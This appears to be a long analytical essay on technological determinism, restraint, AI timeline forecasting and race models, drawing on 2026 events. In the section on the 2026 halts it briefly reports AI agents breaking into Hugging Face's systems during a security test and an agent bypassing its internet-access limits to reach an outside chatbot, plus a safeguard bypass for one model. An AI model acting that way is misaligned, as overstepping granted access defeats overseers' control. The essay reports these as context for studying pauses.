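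AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would have done to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then study the promising ones in depth. They have investigated three (nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials) and list about a dozen more that they haven't.

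Maas defines restraint more loosely. The essay includes delays that nobody intended, such as the late invention of the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that appeared in 1733 after people had been weaving for 5,000 years. A longer list had about 160 candidates, but Maas said many of them needed much more analysis. At least two of the published examples are doubtful. Historians have largely discredited the Tokugawa "firearms ban". Maas thinks the electric car lost to petrol because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also go further and refuel quickly.

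Maas argues that any such survey probably undercounts restraint, because people forget the weapons that states planned but never built. He also argues that when people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. This bias is real, but counting every abandoned project as restraint would overcount it, since many really would not have worked.

All of these researchers started with cases of restraint. None of them first listed the technologies that somebody had a strong reason to want and then counted how many were built. Without knowing how many such technologies there were, we can't tell whether 160 cases make restraint common or extremely rare. The lists do prove that restraint happens, and they are useful for studying how.

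The two other cases that AI Impacts investigated are a good test of the substitutes argument, because the benefits were large and quick. Korzekwa estimates that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

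Neither case refutes Barnett and colleagues, whose claim is about technologies that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa considers this weak incentive the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI. Regulators also have different incentives from companies, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well.

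### Can the claim be tested?

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim halfway through. They begin by arguing that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, and end by arguing only that technologies with overwhelming advantages do. His charge that the position is unfalsifiable applies to the narrower claim too, because a determinist can say that any technology people could have developed but didn't must not have been decisively important.

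Drago is right about how people can use the argument, and the nuclear power example shows how it could mislead them, since restraint itself can make a technology look unprofitable. But its defenders could still make the claim testable by fixing the size of the advantage and a deadline in advance. For example:

*If a technology is feasible, and would within ten years raise its adopter's income by at least 5% or give it a decisive military advantage, and no substitute offers half as much, then someone will be using it within 20 years of its becoming feasible, whatever bans exist, in at least 90% of cases.*

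The numbers are only examples. Researchers could list technologies from old engineering journals and defence plans, and ask assessors to rate each one using only what experts wrote at the time. Suppose 20 met the conditions. If the true rate is 90%, there is a 13% chance that 16 or fewer would arrive on time, so a result of 16 would be only weak evidence against the claim. The chance of 12 or fewer is less than 1 in 2,000, so that result would refute the claim.

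Finding enough suitable cases is hard because very few technologies have offered so much so quickly, and assessors would already know what happened to most of them. Researchers could avoid the second problem by rating technologies whose outcomes are still unknown, such as embryo gene editing, but they would then have to wait 20 years for an answer.

### The halts of 2026

In 2026 a government and a company each briefly stopped work on, or access to, some of the most capable AI models. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It understood that officials were worried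 about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model. Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The models were off the market for 19 days. The order shows that a government can withdraw a leading model within hours, using legal powers it already has. But the order applied to one company, and Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed on sale. It also restricted access to finished models without banning the training of better ones.

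OpenAI's halts were voluntary, and they did affect training. In July, during a security test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Yet by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, the model whose abilities had helped prompt the pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

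On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The company then stopped training and evaluating its latest models. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the pause affected only internal development and that ChatGPT kept running. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

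These halts show that a leading company can stop despite competition, even when it expects to lose ground. They are weak evidence about whether anyone could stop for years. A company can make up two weeks, and its customers will hardly notice. The disadvantage of stopping grows as competitors catch up, and none of the halts lasted long enough for that to happen. Strong and weak determinism both allow for short interruptions, so the halts do little to distinguish them. A company that kept its training on hold after a rival had overtaken it would provide better evidence.

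A two-week pause may delay later models by less than two weeks, because researchers can use the time to prepare the next large run. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and safety tests in August. The delay could also be longer than the pause if engineers have to rebuild their systems before restarting.

These episodes don't remove Maas's reasons for caution about AI. Countries and companies have found it easier to drop projects that had a long, uncertain path to success and nothing to sell along the way, especially when a single institution controlled the work. AI companies already earn money from each model, and several are near the frontier. AI development is also harder to inspect. Korzekwa points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

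### "Someone else will build it"

Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation "or to wait for others to initiate it". Many people in AI companies reason similarly that if they refuse to build a powerful system, somebody else will, so they may as well build it themselves.

That conclusion does not follow from inevitability. If a cure for a disease is certain to come, getting it a year earlier still saves a year's worth of patients. Being certain that a technology will arrive is not a reason to speed it up or to delay it. Barnett and colleagues' case for speed depends on expecting automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. Someone who expected it to bring disaster could agree that automation is inevitable and still want to delay it.

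The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a company's work speeds up AI. If others would immediately take the company's place, AI arrives on the same date whether or not the company takes part. If its work does bring AI forward, its refusal would cause a delay. Suppose the leading developer would finish in January 2030 and the next one in July. If the leader quits and nothing else changes, AI arrives six months later. The delay would be shorter if the leader's staff and investors moved to the second company, and longer if that company had been relying on copying the leader.

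Drago, by contrast, argues that people who truly believed in an inevitable cause would not need to do anything about it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. This criticism is unfair, because a person can believe that something is inevitable and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. But that person then has to admit that people's choices can affect the date.

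A better version of "someone else will build it" concerns who gets there first. Maas describes the worry that if careful developers hold back, less scrupulous ones will take the lead. Whether this justifies taking part depends on how much more careful the first group is and whether its work speeds up everyone else. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By late September, according to Qianlong, Anthropic had paused non-essential training after security incidents of its own, and the heads of both companies had publicly supported a slower pace. Siddiqui reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI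 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed shared safety thresholds, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. So someone else may build the technology if one company holds back alone, but perhaps not if several hold back together.

Bostrom's 2002 case for promoting superintelligence also relied on the claim that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". That reasoning works only if the danger stays the same while we wait. If researchers can use the time to make AI safer, the danger will be smaller when people face it later.

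### What a two-year delay costs and gains

Suppose two people agree that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, is certain to arrive. They disagree about whether to delay it by two years. The delay costs the lives that AI would have saved in that time, but leaves more time to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. It saves lives on balance if

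reduction in risk × 8 billion > 2 × lives saved by AI each year

All the figures in the table are invented for illustration. The person who favours speed expects AI to prevent about half of the world's deaths and doubts that two more years of safety research would achieve much.

| | Favours speed | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lives AI would save each year | 30 million | 2 million |
| Lives lost through a two-year delay | 60 million | 4 million |
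| Risk of catastrophe without the delay | 2% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the delay | 1.9% | 8% |
| Expected lives saved by the lower risk | 8 million | 160 million |
| Net effect of the delay | 52 million lives lost | 156 million lives saved |

With the first person's estimate of the benefits, the delay is worth it only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. With the second person's, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough. Speed is better only for someone who accepts the first person's view of both the benefits and the risk. Other numbers would give a different pattern, and anyone who also counts future generations will give much more weight to the catastrophe.

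The calculation assumes that people use the two years well. During its August pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems from the internet and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A delay without such work would bring the losses in the table and few of the benefits. A delay could also increase the risk if only the careful developers observed it. If a less careful company took the lead as a result and the risk rose from 2% to 2.5%, the expected loss would be another 40 million lives.

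## Forecasting when a technology will arrive

A debate over whether to delay AI by two years makes sense only if people can move the date, and a forecaster has to take a view on that before naming one. Let c stand for a course that people might follow, such as heavy investment, light investment or a ban. The chance that a technology arrives by time t is

P(arrival by t) = Σ P(c) × P(arrival by t, given c)

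The overall chance of arrival is the average of the chances on each course, weighted by how likely people are to follow that course.

A strong determinist can give a single distribution of arrival dates without combining separate forecasts for each course that budgets and politics might take. That is reasonable if the technology would arrive at about the same time on every course, or if incentives make one course so likely that the others barely affect the forecast. A weak determinist needs a separate distribution for each course, conditional on that course being taken. The probability of arrival may eventually approach certainty on every course, as Bostrom's conjecture suggests, even if the expected dates are decades apart. A weak determinist can also combine these distributions into one, but the result depends on guesses about budgets and politics, which the forecaster should publish along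 with the date.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most technology forecasts extend a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

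cost = C₀ × e^(−kt)

Here t is time and k is the rate of improvement.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a paper on why aeroplanes got cheaper as factories built more of them. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts, he thought labour costs fell because workers gained experience with the process and had better tools. In its general form, the law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date, x, doubles:

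cost = C₁ × x^(−b)

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can be true of the same technology. If total production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with k = b × g, and under either law, cost plotted against time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The two give different forecasts when investment changes. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and production has been doubling every two years. Its cost will fall by 90% after 10.3 doublings, or about 21 years. If buyers lose interest and each doubling takes four years instead, the same fall will take about 41 years if production lowers the cost, but still about 21 if time alone does.

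| What lowers the cost | Production doubles every two years | Production doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone (Moore) | 21 years | 21 years |
| Production alone (Wright) | 21 years | 41 years |
| Half time, half production | 21 years | 28 years |

So a forecaster who believes Wright's law must also forecast spending. Most historical data don't help much in choosing between the laws, because production of most technologies has grown fairly steadily. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both and finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast for a technology was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, as with solar panels.

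Wartime production avoids that problem, because armies order tanks and aircraft when they need them, whatever the price. In 2022 François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer used American military production in the Second World War as a natural experiment, and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued anyway. This result corresponds to the last row of the table, and suggests that investors and governments can change when a technology arrives, though by less than Wright's law alone implies.

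### How wrong a trend is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in forecasts of a technology's cost should be. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock with a permanent effect. The forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead.

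The forecast can then go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated average was off to begin with. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the bracket comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in estimating the average. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. When the forecast horizon is longer than the data record (τ > m), the error in estimating the average is a larger source of uncertainty than the shocks.

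Farmer and Lafond's estimates for two products, put into this formula with all the years of data they had, give very different results for a forecast ten years ahead:

| | Transistors | Primary aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Typical yearly shock (K) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Expected fall in cost over ten years | 148-fold | 18% |
| Typical error in the forecast cost | a factor of 2.4 | a factor of 1.3 |
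| The same error expressed as a date | under 2 years | about 15 years |

The aluminium forecast is closer on cost and almost useless on dates. To predict *when* something will reach a given level, its progress has to be fast compared with the noise. (Good and bad years also tend to cluster, which makes the real errors somewhat larger than these.)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the five yearly changes before each date. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, from DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for the clustering, the errors grew the further ahead the forecast, much as the formula predicts, and errors for very different products followed the same distribution.

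This is good evidence that trends tend to persist, but they chose the 53 technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. By their account, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for decades. Their method also predicts the cost of technologies that already exist, while predicting an arrival requires knowing which point on the curve counts as arrival. For solar panels, that might be when their electricity costs the same as electricity from coal. For an AI that can do a scientist's job, nobody knows which test score would count.

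### Did Moore's law have its own logic?

Computer chips are the hardest case for anyone who denies that technology follows an internal logic, as the historian Paul Ceruzzi argued in 2005. Chip density had risen at a nearly steady exponential pace for forty years while politics and business changed a great deal, and he thought historians who dismissed determinism had not dealt with this fact.

But the industry worked hard to keep the pace steady. In 1987 American chip makers and the US government set up a research consortium, Sematech. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed how small circuits should be in each coming year and which problems suppliers had to solve first. Suppliers would miss the sale if their equipment was late and find no customers if it was early, so everyone had a reason to aim for the same date. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

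Keeping to the schedule also took more and more researchers. Fisher and Severini cite economists' estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. The same economists found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, an industry with its early-1970s staff would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that took two.

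Ceruzzi was still partly right, because the industry could meet the roadmap's targets only as long as physics allowed transistors to keep shrinking and getting faster and cheaper, which it did for decades. Physics made this progress possible, and the industry set its pace. A determinist can answer that profits from each generation of chips paid for the next, so the spending was almost certain. That may be true, but it is a claim about incentives, and it would have been false if customers had stopped wanting faster computers.

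### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

AI forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

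Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. Extending the seven-month trend for 20 months from the 50-minute horizon of early 2025 would have given a forecast of about six hours. That is about two doublings too low, though the comparison is rough because METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

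The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

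A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which is reassuring for current forecasts.

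The more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks represent other kinds of work. When METR tried tasks that need judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

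If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the one on the chart between June and October 2026, and if that continues, the lag will keep growing. Some critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. That could explain part of the gap, but not by itself why it is widening.

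### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend at a constant rate assumes that whatever produces the progress stays the same. AI may now be making that assumption false, because it does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data that Anthropic let METR examine. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the difference. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

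Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes three steps by which the acceleration could feed on itself. Better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but calls the runaway acceleration that might follow "far from inevitable".

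The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecast sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

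They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods project the same recent speed-up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's views have also changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's report in November. A group that revises this often is paying attention to evidence, but further revisions are likely, and nobody outside the group can check the redacted evidence behind the latest one.

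The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasters hope this assumption proves wrong, since they call it incredibly urgent to pause or pace the most advanced development. An unconditional forecast must therefore include the probability of a slowdown. If the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and a slowdown would rule it out, then a 17% chance of a slowdown lowers the overall chance to about 50%.

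Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If a slowdown happens and the AI researcher doesn't arrive, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Forecasters should therefore say in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 presumably doesn't count, but a six-month pause by two of the leading companies might.

### From 27 hours to a working month

Different conditions can change a forecast by many months. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. For models to go from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 167, the horizon must double log₂(167/27) = 2.6 times. At the current rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 9.5 months from November 2026. At half that rate, which is close to METR's older seven-month trend, it takes 19 months.

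Now add a one-year halt, and assume that progress afterwards resumes at the old rate with no catching up.

| | No halt | One-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 21.5 months (September 2028) |
| Half the current rate | 19 months (June 2028) | 31 months (June 2029) |

Suppose the current rate continues and there is a 30% chance of such a halt. The mean date moves back by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months (matching the doubling time only by coincidence), to late December 2027. But the technology is unlikely to arrive in December, because there is a 70% chance that it arrives around September 2027 and a 30% chance that it arrives around September 2028. Uncertainty about the measurements would spread each of these over several months. A regulator who prepared for the mean date would probably be more than three months late.

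This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. The 30% is invented, and the longest halt in 2026 lasted weeks. A horizon of 167 hours would also mean only that a model succeeds half the time at month-long tasks of the kind METR can check. But the calculation shows why a weak determinist should report the separate dates rather than a single average. People who learn that a halt has been agreed, or ruled out, can then discard one column of the table.

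### How earlier forecasts of AI did

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

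Some of the misses were very large. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The AI 2027 scenario, which many people considered extreme, predicted faster progress than occurred but was still among the most accurate forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to 75%.

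Todd attributes his own errors partly to how he chose between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. This doesn't show that the steepest trend is always the best guess. All these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so the same unexpected result affected them all, and they are in effect one test of trend-following rather than dozens. If progress had slowed, the same people would have overestimated it.

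Even if extrapolating trend lines gave accurate forecasts for many years, that would not explain why the trends held. Todd's 2025 argument relied on four sources of progress continuing: training on more data with more computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models reason for longer, and building software that lets them act as agents. Companies pay for all four. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Faster progress in the targeted subjects is what one would expect if progress follows effort, but their answers are easy to check because of the nature of the subjects, and almost anyone developing AI would have targeted them for that reason.

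A determinist could say that the investment was predictable, because each improvement promised more profit. That assumption has held so far. But a forecaster who relies on it is predicting the behaviour of investors, suppliers and governments, and the trend line doesn't show when they will change their minds. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow AI progress, leaving aside the help that AI gives to research. To tell whether progress follows an internal logic or depends on steady investment, we would need to see a large, lasting change in spending. If progress hardly slowed after a sharp cut, strong determinism would gain a lot of support. Nobody has seen such a cut in the period these trends cover.

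### What forecasters assume about history

People who see the same data still disagree, and Fisher and Severini think the reasons are mostly philosophical. They say any forecaster must take a position on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether long-run progress will be exponential, linear or stagnant. Those who expect a transformation tend to assume that long trends continue. Sceptics tend to expect limits or decline to look far ahead. Acemoglu, for example, restricted his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

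People extrapolated from exponential curves before computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general law of acceleration on the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. Forecasts that assume growth will level off can also be wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of Ray Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but believes that each gives way to a new one with a steeper curve.

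Early data can't settle this kind of dispute. On a standard S-curve with a ceiling L, the growth rate at level h is k × (1 − h/L), where k is the initial rate. If AI time horizons had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the growth rate at 27 hours would be only 2.7% below its initial value, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's doubling time. Models would reach 167 hours in ten months, compared with 9.5 without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 200 hours they would need almost 16 months, and with a ceiling of 150 they would never reach it. METR's finding that growth has sped up is some evidence against a nearby ceiling, but almost none about a more distant one.

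Surveys of experts don't avoid these assumptions. Fisher and Severini point out that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejected the arguments of Kurzweil and his allies and used expert surveys instead, but those same arguments may have influenced the experts surveyed. Fisher and Severini are right that forecasters should state their views on history openly, but they go too far if they mean that evidence matters little in the dispute. The researchers who expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a major mathematics problem were factually wrong, and a forecaster's assumptions should lose credibility when they produce errors that large.

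### A date is not a use

Even a perfect forecast of a capability would leave out most of what people want to know about it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by August 2026 it had settled five. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Three of the four that failed were about use: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five prominent predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit Todd's results. Most forecasters he scored underestimated what AI could do but correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

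When a technology comes into use depends on many people who do not build it. A hospital that buys software to read scans still has to decide who checks the results and who is liable for a missed tumour, and its radiologists also do work other than reading scans. An employer may need years to reorganise around a system that took months to build. Such changes take longer in some countries and industries than in others, so the same capability can come into use at many different dates.

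Someone can predict when a technology will arrive and still know little about its later price or use, as nuclear and solar power show. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, two years before the launch of the first solar-powered satellite. Predicting both dates exactly would have given a forecaster no reason to expect the price changes that followed. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, while the price of a solar module had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. The forecaster also couldn't have known from the dates that France would come to rely on reactors while Germany would close all of its own.

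## Models of states that choose to race or pause

Governments will help decide when advanced AI arrives, and each will watch what its rivals do. Researchers model these choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The models usually cover one decision by two states, whereas Dafoe's theory of competition covers many societies over centuries.

Most of the models treat technology as fixed, or exogenous. The modeller assumes that someone can build the technology, assigns a value to getting it first and a danger to rushing, and then works out how the states respond. A modeller can do this for convenience without being a determinist, and the result can still depend on the states' choices, since a careful state may end up with a safe system where a hasty one would cause a disaster. But in most of these models somebody always gets the technology.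 Such models assume what weak and strong determinists both claim, that the technology will arrive, so they cannot be evidence for that claim.

Payoffs are numbers that rank the possible results by how much a state wants them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to represent the views of people who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Each number is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and its rival faces the same table.

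| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

A state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. If racing against a rival that paused were worth 2.5 instead of 4, mutual pausing would also be stable, because a state that expected its rival to pause would do best to pause too. The case for racing therefore depends on the payoffs, and the models differ mainly in where their payoffs come from.

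### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
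2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

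Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore stays back as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

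Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They think the last case is close to real AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
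|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because a team bears the risk of its own carelessness only when it wins. Each of five equal teams wins a fifth of the time, so a small cut in safety adds less to its expected loss than it would for one of two teams, but improves its chance of winning by just as much. When capabilities are public, extra teams also put the runner-up closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

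Information raises the risk because it lets teams learn that they are in a close race. A leader with a rival close behind may give up nearly all its precautions. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions, but its safety level cannot go above 1.

Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so if skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk by making a weak winner less likely. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, similarly find that information about rivals has two opposing effects, since states that learn they are far apart compete less.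 They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

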